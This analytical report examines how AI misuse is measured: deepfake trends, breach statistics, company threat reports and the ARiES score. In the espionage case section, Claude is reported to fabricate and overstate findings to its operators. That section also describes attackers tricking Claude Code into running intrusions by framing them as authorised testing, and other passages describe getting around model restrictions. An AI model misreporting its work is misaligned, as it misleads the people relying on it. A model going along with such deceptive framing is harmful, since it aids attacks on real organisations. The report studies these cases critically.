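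The test is too harsh on the database because the two series don't cover the same events. The database sample includes incidents outside California, complaints about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards a wildfire. The monthly counts are also so small, between zero and four, that they would fluctuate by chance even if the database held a perfectly random sample of California's collisions. A matched sample would probably correlate better, though matching would not remove the effect of a burst of publicity.

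Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people can do better than a formula. They read the incident reports, set aside the Tesla cases and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. This is a sensible way to use a database, but they had already analysed the official record. Testing how well the approach works would require a panel that had never seen the California data.

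### From crashes to crimes

If news-based counts track crashes poorly, they probably track fraud at least as poorly, because crashes are easier to record than most crimes. A collision involves a damaged car and a known operator, and the law requires it to be reported. Fraudsters hide, and their victims may be too embarrassed to report the fraud or unaware that AI was involved.

The California comparison can't confirm this, however, and some kinds of misuse may be exceptions. Many self-driving collisions only damage property and have little news value, whereas a deepfake of a head of state is likely to make headlines. A database might therefore capture a larger share of political deepfakes than of minor crashes. The comparison also concerns month-to-month changes, and a database that misses those could still show a large change over several years.

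Exposure is also harder to define for misuse. Companies log the miles their cars drive, but the equivalent for fraud would be the number of attempts, including failed and unnoticed ones. When banks block one kind of scam, fraudsters may switch to another or make more attempts, so a successful defence can change exposure as well as the rate of harm.

### The deepfake trend and its denominator

Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to deepfakes, where they had no official record to check against. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from March 2017 to September 2025, and proceeded in four steps:

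1. They adjusted the most recent months upwards to allow for late reports.
2. They estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can "star" a project to bookmark it, and the team added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months.
3. They fitted a model that predicted each month's incidents from this exposure index, the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time.
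4. They treated the gap between actual and predicted incidents as the level of risk, and used an algorithm to find dates when its average shifted.

The algorithm found a lasting upward shift in March 2022, when deepfake incidents in the database rose from an average of fewer than one every three months to 6.5 a month. The risk signal then stayed above its historical average for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake harm had moved irreversibly from dormant to "endemic", meaning it persists at a steady level.

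The raw counts leave little doubt that recorded deepfake incidents became far more common, though most of the increase came in 2023. Judging whether deepfakes also became more harmful per use depends on the exposure index, which relies on stars. Stars are a weak measure of use because people can star a tool without running it, or run it without starring it. The index covers six face-swapping tools and two voice-cloning tools, but no commercial voice-cloning services. The team also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it could not grow more than tenfold over eight and a half years.

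That limit matters because incidents per month rose by a factor of about 22 from just before the break to the period after it. If reporting stayed constant and people made 22 times as many deepfakes, the rate of harm per deepfake stayed flat; if they made 100 times as many, it fell by nearly four-fifths. Growth on that scale is possible. Mengesha and colleagues cite an industry figure showing that the number of deepfakes detected worldwide quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 alone, although detection counts have reporting problems of their own.

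Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly stars lose weight, along with several statistical settings, and found a shift from low to high risk each time. But every version used stars, so these checks can't show what would happen with a different measure of exposure. The date of the main break also varied. It fell in February 2022 with two faster rates of decay, in September 2021 in a rerun with the original 24-month rate, and in January 2023 with a more sensitive setting of the algorithm. The paper attributes the break to the release of two popular face-swapping tools in March 2022, and the varying dates weaken that explanation. The paper's appendix also links the viral spread of one of the tools to 2023.

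The more sensitive setting also produced a separate final period, from February to September 2025. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most ever, yet the risk signal fell almost to its historical average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in the signal could reflect a real improvement or just a fast-growing denominator. Their three forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month.

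### "Mitigated" or "unmitigated"

The paper labels deepfakes "endemic unmitigated", although they qualify as "endemic mitigated" under its own six-phase rules. That category covers steady or declining risk signals between 0.14 and 0.54 standard deviations above average, and the deepfake signal after March 2022 was at 0.43 and declining slightly. Abraham and colleagues report this but prefer "unmitigated" as the more conservative label because no outside measure has been shown to reduce deepfake risk at a structural level.

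They applied their preferred label using a simpler scheme with three phases: dormant, active outbreak and endemic unmitigated. Because it has no "mitigated" phase, the scheme automatically labels any steady signal above the lower threshold "unmitigated". To a legislator, "mitigated" suggests that existing safeguards are working, while "unmitigated" suggests that new ones are needed.

Neither label has much evidence behind it. The six-phase rules use only the level and direction of the signal, so they can't show whether a safeguard caused a decline. The team also compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other measures. Risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and rose significantly after Facebook launched a contest to improve deepfake detection in December 2019. But the database was then recording less than one deepfake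 incident every three months on average, so one or two news stories could have produced either result.

The analysis also gives every incident equal weight, so a harmless demonstration video counts as much as a multimillion-dollar fraud. The phase labels were meant to be more careful than the blog statement behind a newspaper headline about deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale". But they describe how often reports appear, not how much people lose.

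### A method that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues take a simpler approach and allow the analyst to give no verdict. The analyst first writes a question that specifies the people or things at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For deepfake investment scams, the question is how many US residents who encounter an online investment scam using deepfake media lose money in a calendar year.

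The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available tier of evidence:

| Tier | Basis for the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative record, such as compulsory crash reports | High |
| 2 | A calculation from partial or related data | Medium |
| 3 | Expert judgement | Low |
| 4 | Nothing adequate, so the analyst abstains | None |

An estimate falls into tier 4 if its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares how fast they grew. For the self-driving cars, crash reports grew by a factor of 1.9 and mileage by a factor of 3.3, so harm per mile changed by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 3.3, or about 0.58. The directions of the two trends then determine the trajectory:

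| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Comparing growth is easier than estimating totals because it doesn't require knowing what share of victims complain, as long as that share stays the same. If 5% complain in both years, complaints grow at the same rate as the number of victims. But if a scandal prompts a larger share to come forward, complaints will grow faster. Total harm can also grow on a "mitigating" trajectory, as it did for self-driving cars.

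Mengesha and colleagues judged the trajectory of deepfake investment scams "unclassifiable". Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI, so no comparable AI figure exists for the year before. The AI Incident Database was even less useful, because estimates based on the matching incidents for 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166 victims. For exposure, Mengesha and colleagues found only loosely related industry statistics. They thought exposure was more likely than not growing faster than harm, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but they did not trust the estimates enough to classify it.

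This tentative lean towards "mitigating" seems to contradict the "endemic unmitigated" label, even though the two papers share three authors and both use the AI Incident Database. The results differ partly because Abraham and colleagues covered deepfake incidents of every kind over eight and a half years, while Mengesha and colleagues compared two recent years of one type of fraud in one country. For 2025 the results are closer than the labels, since incidents in the more sensitive deepfake analysis also grew more slowly than its measure of exposure.

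They also use similar words for different things. Abraham and colleagues reserve "mitigated" for harms that safeguards are visibly containing. In the trajectory method, "mitigating" requires only that exposure grow faster than harm. Mengesha and colleagues suggest this pattern could mean people are learning to recognise the scams. It could equally happen if nobody's defences had improved but fraudsters used cheap tools to send millions of poor fakes that fooled almost nobody.

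"Unclassifiable" is the better-supported answer for investment scams. It also shows officials what to collect: the number of scam attempts people encounter and a consistent measure of deepfake use in complaints. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a careless reader could take the verdict as a reason to do nothing.

They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. Recorded data breaches across the financial sector rose about 40% in a year, from 927 to 1,300, while those at companies identified as large fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations supplied the data. No source recorded how far AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI in some way, but under that assumption a count of AI-enabled attacks is almost the same as a count of sophisticated attacks.

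### Japan's 830 reports and Britain's "marked rise"

Official figures from autumn 2026 raise the same difficulties. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of personal data breaches through unauthorised access between 1 and 16 October, according to its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent breach trends. It received 303 in all of September and 166 in April. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the total for the previous fiscal year as 1,256.

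The commission counts reports rather than attacks. Companies must report suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and the monthly totals use the date the commission received the first report, not the date of the intrusion. When a company outsources its data processing, both the company and its contractor may report the same event. If hackers broke into one contractor with 50 clients, the commission could receive 51 reports. This may matter a good deal, since breaches through contractors have surged, according to the news site Nippon.com (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, 2026). The figures also miss attacks on public bodies and on companies that report through other ministries, such as banks and telecoms firms.

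Even so, the increase probably reflects more than changes in reporting. Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people rose from five in September to 22 in the first 16 days of October, and companies have less discretion to overlook a breach of that size. Duplicate reports could still account for some of the rise, and the number of people affected was unknown in almost a quarter of October's reports.

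The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI, and Xinhua's story doesn't mention it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the attacks were "powered by AI tools". That may be true, but the breach counts can't support it. Breaches would increase suddenly if AI had made attacks easier, but also if hackers had found a weakness in one widely used product. Telling these explanations apart would take technical evidence from the individual intrusions.

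*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The story gives no number of attacks and no figure for an earlier period, so readers can't tell whether the rise was 20% or tenfold. But the NCSC did support the link to AI, saying that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that developers originally built for authorised security testing and that lets AI agents carry out steps of an attack. Identifying the attackers' software is much stronger evidence of AI use than a jump in total breaches.

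A count of incidents is weaker evidence of AI's counterfactual contribution. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It said AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and enabled more of them. That would still be a real contribution, but a count of attacks can't measure it.

Three weeks earlier, officials had sounded less certain, saying that software makers were finding many more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if the autumn attacks mostly used old weaknesses, or if victims' reports reached the agency late. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, calls it "highly likely"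 that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. This is a forecast, so it does not give legislators a second observation of the rise described in the November statement.

Both countries' figures would be unclassifiable as evidence about the rate of harm by the standards of Mengesha and colleagues, because neither includes a count of attempted attacks. The increase could be due to more attempts, a higher success rate or both. Government agencies may be able to narrow this down, since companies disclose details to them that never reach a public database.

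## What AI companies report about misuse of their own models

An AI company can see the requests people type into its models, which a news-based database almost never records. In Ruth's case, the chatbot's developer could have found the gang's script in its logs, but it would have had no record of the phone call or the money.

### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer's logs can include prompts, the model's replies, the software tools the model ran, and account details such as where the user logged in from. These logs are strong evidence that an attacker used AI. Investigators who start from the victim's side have to infer it. The Stack, a technology news site, describes how the security firm Volexity made this inference in October 2025 about a hacking group it called UTA0388. The group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and its "nonsensical decisions" made Volexity highly confident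 that the group used large language models, but the firm warned that no single piece of evidence can settle the question.

Logs are much weaker evidence of what happened outside the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude models to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic believes a test firing failed, because the group returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. In influence operations, the company cannot track the content after it is posted, so it relies on outside researchers and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone saw it.

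Developers also see only how their own models are used. One service for life-science researchers sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and Anthropic could not tell from its own logs how much that model helped. When hackers use a customer's stolen access key, their activity is traced to the customer, so a company can misidentify who made a request even if it correctly reports what its model did.

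Companies have conflicting incentives when they disclose misuse. By reporting it, a company warns other companies and potential victims but also admits that its safeguards failed. Reporting that a model did the work of a team of hackers advertises the model and may sway lawmakers who are deciding how to regulate the company's competitors. Anthropic also used its September report to accuse seven Chinese labs, all commercial rivals, of copying Claude's outputs, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. A company with these incentives could overstate its model's abilities and understate the resulting harm in the same report.

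### The November 2025 espionage case

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group that it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and succeeded in a "handful" of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

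The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person chose each target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators had tricked Claude into treating the work as authorised security testing. Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People approved the most consequential steps, such as starting a break-in or taking data out of a victim's network. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

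The most widely repeated figure was Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude therefore accounted for 86% to 99% of the time spent on that stage, but the operator made the decision to move from searching to attacking. This comparison leaves out the time the group spent building its framework.

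Anthropic also applied the figure to different totals. The full report attributes 10 to 20% of "total effort" to people, and the summary attributes 80 to 90% of "the campaign" to AI. Both phrases cover more than tactical work, since a campaign includes choosing targets and preparing tools.

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results carefully. An estimate based on activity counts a false finding as work done, whereas a measure of counterfactual contribution would subtract the time people spent checking it.

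Even a precise figure for the share of the work a model did would not measure how much the model added beyond what the user could have done without it. A spreadsheet program does nearly all the arithmetic in a company's accounts, but the company would lose little by switching to another one.

### The critics' objections

Security specialists' first complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and the researcher Kevin Beaumont also complained about the missing indicators, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Volexity had included indicators in its report a month earlier.

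Anthropic wrote that it shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. Private sharing may have protected the known victims, but it did not help organisations that Anthropic had not identified, and it gave outsiders no way to check Anthropic's account.

Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software, but did not name any. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. If she is right, Claude added much less to what the group could have done without it. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" but thought critics were missing the importance of an AI system largely coordinating them. Live Science's *Experts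 divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports both views.

Ordinary tools can carry out each step while a model saves the labour of linking the steps, so Mitrokotsa and Wilkes disagree less than they seem to. Running the group's framework and a conventional script against the same test network would show how much labour the model saved, but Anthropic published no such comparison. It argued instead that the use of ordinary tools made the case more worrying, because other groups could easily copy the method.

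The third complaint was about Anthropic's motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had a stake in the argument.

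A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. Anthropic also admitted, against its own interest, that attackers had tricked its model and that the model had then given them false results. A company would be unlikely to invent those details to advertise itself. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that the story was probably overstated, but that the errors and the small number of successful break-ins seemed believable.

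Anthropic made one large error in its own favour. It originally wrote in its summary that the AI made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The news site Firstpost reported that Claude could perform thousands of actions per second.

### Which claims later evidence supports

In June 2026, three Anthropic employees published more technical detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They described the kind of weakness the group exploited and how the group moved through a victim's cloud systems, and reported that it had prepared tens of thousands of a victim's internal records for theft. These details answer some of the complaints about vagueness, but they come from the same company and, presumably, the same logs.

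| Claim | Support beyond the November report |
|---|---|
| Hackers use AI agents to carry out linked stages of an attack | Britain's NCSC reported similar tools in attacks on several sectors in November 2026 |
| The group had about 30 targets and a handful of successes | More detail from Anthropic, but no named victims |
| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | An Anthropic witness repeated the estimate to Congress under oath |
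| The Chinese state sponsored the group | Anthropic's stated confidence, without published evidence |
| The campaign was the first of its kind | Anthropic's belief, which depends on what counts as large-scale and autonomous |
| Claude fabricated findings | Outside experts found it plausible, and Anthropic had little reason to invent it |

The general claim is now well supported, but most of the specific claims still depend on Anthropic's own account. Better corroboration is possible. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described Russian-linked hackers who reached their targets through compromised hotel Wi-Fi systems, and noted that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July. Two companies that observe the same method from different positions can find errors in each other's accounts.

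### How the case reached Congress

On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The letter's twelve footnotes refer to only two sources, Anthropic's report and a *Wall Street Journal* story about it. The committee was otherwise fairly careful. It mentioned the fabricated findings in its letter and called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the accompanying press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Anthropic had written that it believed this was the first documented case of its kind, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) stated this as fact.

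Other qualifications were dropped at the hearing on 17 December. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), includes statements by Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, later wrote about the hearing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*.

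| Speaker or writer | Human involvement | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November | 10 to 20% of the effort, including key approvals | Roughly 30 worldwide |
| Committee's letter | Mainly at "strategic decision points" | Approximately 30 |
| Brecheen | "Little to no human interaction" | No number given |
| Coates | Only at "a few decision points" | "Multiple targets across the United States" |
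| Lee | The campaign was "largely autonomous" | "Approximately 30 US targets" |

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, changed the estimate more subtly by telling the subcommittees that the group had automated about 80 to 90% of the work "that previously required humans". That wording turns an estimate of who did the work into a comparison with the past. Hackers were automating scans and password tests long before Claude, so some of Claude's work had not required humans for years.

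Not every proposal at the hearing depended on these claims. Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on Brecheen's subcommittee, wanted to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Sharing helps whether AI does 90% of an attack or none of it. Coates argued that defenders must rely more on automation because human-driven defences will struggle to keep up. His argument is stronger if attacks run at machine speed, so legislators considering it have more reason to ask how Anthropic measured the campaign.

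### The AI Risk Enablement Score

Guru and colleagues also introduced a way to grade misuse with a number. The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, gives an account or a hacking technique between 0 and 100 points, using three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, and efforts to avoid detection |
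| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the risk of the interface |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of actual or potential consequences attributable to AI |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model's contribution, rather than the usual meaning of a weakness in the victim's system. Coding agents and direct programming access receive the most interface points because they can automate actions. Claude itself grades the user's technical skill from the prompts and tool use. The totals fall into low, medium, high and critical tiers.

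The espionage group scored the maximum of 100, so it must have received all 30 points for impact, even though it broke into only a handful of its targets and Anthropic reported no deaths or physical damage. The scale can identify the espionage case as urgent, but it could not rank a worse case, such as a later attack that shut down a region's hospitals, above it.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add them. With each component rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two methods are:

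**Additive score = T + V + I**

**Multiplicative score = 100 × (T ÷ 35) × (V ÷ 35) × (I ÷ 30)**

Suppose a user tells Claude that he wants to damage companies and gets it to produce working malware. Investigators give him 28 points for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because they know of no victim. Addition gives a score of 58, while multiplication gives 0.8 × 0.857 × 0 = 0, which would drop his account to the bottom of the list. If investigators then find one minor victim and award 3 points for impact, the additive score rises to 61 and the multiplicative score to about 7.

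Guru and colleagues use a similar scenario to defend adding the components of the score. They want to find dangerous users before anyone gets hurt, and a score that falls to zero whenever one component is missing would hide them. They acknowledge that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Addition can hide differences that multiplication would show. A fraudster with 20 points for threat, 20 for vulnerability and 18 for impact scores 58, the same as the malware writer with no known victim. Multiplication would give the fraudster about 20 and the malware writer 0. Addition also allows a high total when the model contributed nothing. A skilled criminal who causes enormous harm could get 35 for threat and 30 for impact, a total of 65, with no points for the model's contribution. The impact component should prevent this, because it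 is supposed to count only consequences attributable to AI, but investigators would need a baseline to decide which those are.

Much of the problem with multiplication comes from treating "unknown" as zero. A grader who has found no victim could instead enter the harm that the malware would probably cause if used. But multiplying uncertain estimates compounds the uncertainty. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine experts estimated how AI changes the factors in one model of cyber risk. Their estimates varied especially widely for quantities such as the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

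Addition is the sensible choice for deciding which account to investigate next, but neither total is suitable for telling a legislator how much damage AI has caused. A legislator would learn more if Anthropic published the three components separately for each case.

### Why the share of risky accounts rose

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They took this to suggest that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily.

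Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it had detected, keeping the ones with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Someone who spends days inside a victim's network probably leaves a more detailed record than someone who asks for one piece of code, so the selection may favour serious cases. That alone would not produce a rise unless the selection changed during the year.

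In its November report, Anthropic wrote that it had expanded its detection of new kinds of attack after the espionage campaign, which falls in the second half of the study. Such a change could raise the share of riskier accounts among those caught, even if nobody's behaviour changed. As an invented example, suppose 400 riskier accounts and 800 low-risk ones are active in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches a quarter of each group, or 100 and 200, so riskier accounts make up 33% of those caught. Its detection then improves only for riskier accounts, and in the second half it catches 256 of them and another 200 low-risk ones, which raises the riskier share to 56%.

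Better detection could explain the whole rise only if riskier accounts had become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but they also point to changes in what users asked for. Requests for help exploring accounts inside a network became more common, while requests to develop malware and other attack tools became less common. This fits a real shift towards live attacks, but better detection of live attacks would produce the same pattern.

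The scoring rules could also have raised the share. Coding agents earn more interface points, so a move from chat to Claude Code would raise scores even if users did the same things. Among people who used only one kind of interface, Guru and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in risk between interfaces, which suggests this effect is small. They also removed the skill grades to test how much they affected the results, and found that the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed.

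Even a real rise would not necessarily mean greater uplift. If experienced criminals moved to Claude from other tools, their high threat scores would raise the average without AI making anyone more capable. The number of people using AI for cyber operations may well be growing, as Guru and colleagues write, but the growing share of risky accounts in a selected sample can't establish that.

### Speed, scale and depth

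In its September 2026 report, Anthropic comes closer to assessing counterfactual contribution. The report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which the company judges by speed, scale and depth. This comparison is less demanding than the baseline used here, because a criminal who loses access to Claude can often turn to another model. Claude's own contribution may therefore be much smaller than that of AI in general.

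One case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The table sorts some of Anthropic's evidence under its three headings and lists the comparison each would need.

| | What Anthropic reports | What a baseline would require |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | The time similar break-ins took them before they used AI |
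| Scale | In about 34 hours, they took over 2,100 sets of login tokens covering more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work | The number they could have taken with ordinary scripts |
| Depth | They let AI work out unfamiliar systems that they may not have understood themselves | Whether they would otherwise have failed, or found someone with the right skills |

Anthropic fills in the middle column but not the last one. It says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators "even just a year ago". Professional investigators may be good judges of that, but this is their judgement rather than a measurement. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, so its earlier break-ins would make a natural comparison. Controlled experiments, which a later section covers, can measure the difference AI makes more directly.

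Some impressive numbers are also poor measures of what AI contributed. One affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys, but used an existing scanning tool. A grader should credit Claude only with whatever it added to that search.

The harms in the case also need to be classified. The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, which is realised harm. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but this access alone does not show that they stole the records. At an energy company, Anthropic reports only that the attackers claimed they could control customers' electric-car chargers. Such distinctions are easily lost. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that the Russian-linked campaign "hit" over 20 organisations that Anthropic had described as targeted.

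Anthropic cautions that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they "aren't typical misuse" and can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. It also treats autonomy and harm as separate, because a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. A high percentage of work done by AI, as in the espionage case, is therefore a poor guide to severity.

### The biological cases

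The report's biological section presents five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could lead to either treatments or weapons. Anthropic does not say that any of them intended harm, so on the evidence given, the cases would not count as AI misuse incidents as defined here. The scientists did break the company's rules, for example by hiding their location to get around regional restrictions.

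In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on avian influenza. Safety filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two weaker ones. After reading the exchanges, the company estimated that the uplift was mainly clerical and "substantially lower" than its more capable models would have provided.

Comparing a weak Claude model with a strong one helps Anthropic judge whether its filters work, but it doesn't show how much the weak model helps someone who already has a search engine and a colleague. The weak model may add something or nothing. In another case, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, but the report doesn't estimate how long the scientist would have taken alone or assess whether a rival model would have done as well.

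Anthropic says the cases it reports are not evidence that Claude is currently bringing biological threats closer. As a rough indication of how unusual they are, it says a 30-day search of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### OpenAI, Google and the Breakout Scale

Other companies' reports are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they do not share a scoring system. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report linked attackers' behaviour to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, as The Stack notes. It also described some of the software the attackers had built as "consistent with low-to-mid maturity malware", a verbal grade of quality that has no obvious equivalent on a scale from 0 to 100.

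Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a House hearing that Google's threat intelligence group defends the company, its users and its customers. The group includes Mandiant, a firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins, so Google, unlike a company that only runs models, can in principle compare what a hacker asked its Gemini models with what happened in a victim's network. In January 2025, the group wrote that government-backed hackers were becoming more productive with Gemini but had not yet developed new capabilities.

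For influence operations, Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a common scale. Ben Nimmo, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale, and the Brookings Institution published it in 2020. It grades an operation by how far its content spreads:

| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each |
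| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into news or broadcast media |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale handles one problem with the MIT severity scores, which could give a network of fake articles a 2 for the effort involved or a 1 for its lack of effect. Anthropic's September report describes such a network, in which a French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hundreds of fake accounts promoted them. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two because most of the articles it identified attracted little visible interest. In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI placed none of its five cases higher than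 Category Two.

Anthropic rated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic as Category Four. The operation used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station, which aired daily on FM and was carried by local news outlets. But outside investigators found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, years before Claude existed, so much of the operation's reach came from a transmitter it already controlled. Claude may have made the scripts cheaper or more convincing, but the category doesn't show by how much, because it measures how far the material spread and not how much AI contributed. It also doesn't show whether listeners believed what they heard.

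## Misuse claims in news coverage, vendor studies and think-tank reports

Threat reports and database entries often reach lawmakers through journalists, security companies and research institutes. When both the original and the retelling are public, a grader can compare them to find where the meaning changed.

### How eight gangs became 80% of attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware events to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors came from the cybersecurity centre at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and two from Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk software.

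Siegel and colleagues labelled eight ransomware gangs "AI-enabled", added up all of those gangs' attacks, and divided by the total. They do not describe checking whether AI played a part in any particular attack.

| Gang | Events in 2024 | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta | 1,707 | Advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed as general overviews |
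| Akira | 314 | A web page predicting that Akira would begin AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | A security firm's post on how it detected the gang's ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | A page about an attack on one company |
| Funksec | 74 | A security firm's research describing the gang as AI-powered |
| **Total labelled "AI-enabled"** | **2,272** | |
| Play and Medusa | 539 | None, and not counted as "AI-enabled" |
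| **Total** | **2,811** | |

Three-quarters of the labelled events depend on the CISA overviews. The Akira page contains a prediction about 2025, so it can't show what the gang did in 2024. Only the Funksec source's title describes a gang as already using AI, and Funksec accounts for 2.6% of all the events.

Even good evidence that a gang uses AI would not show that it used AI in every attack. Suppose a gang carries out 800 attacks in a year, and one member once asks a chatbot to translate a ransom note. Counting by gang would make all 800 attacks AI-enabled, although only one involved AI. By the same method, every fraud Ruth's callers committed would be AI-enabled because they once used a chatbot to tidy a script.

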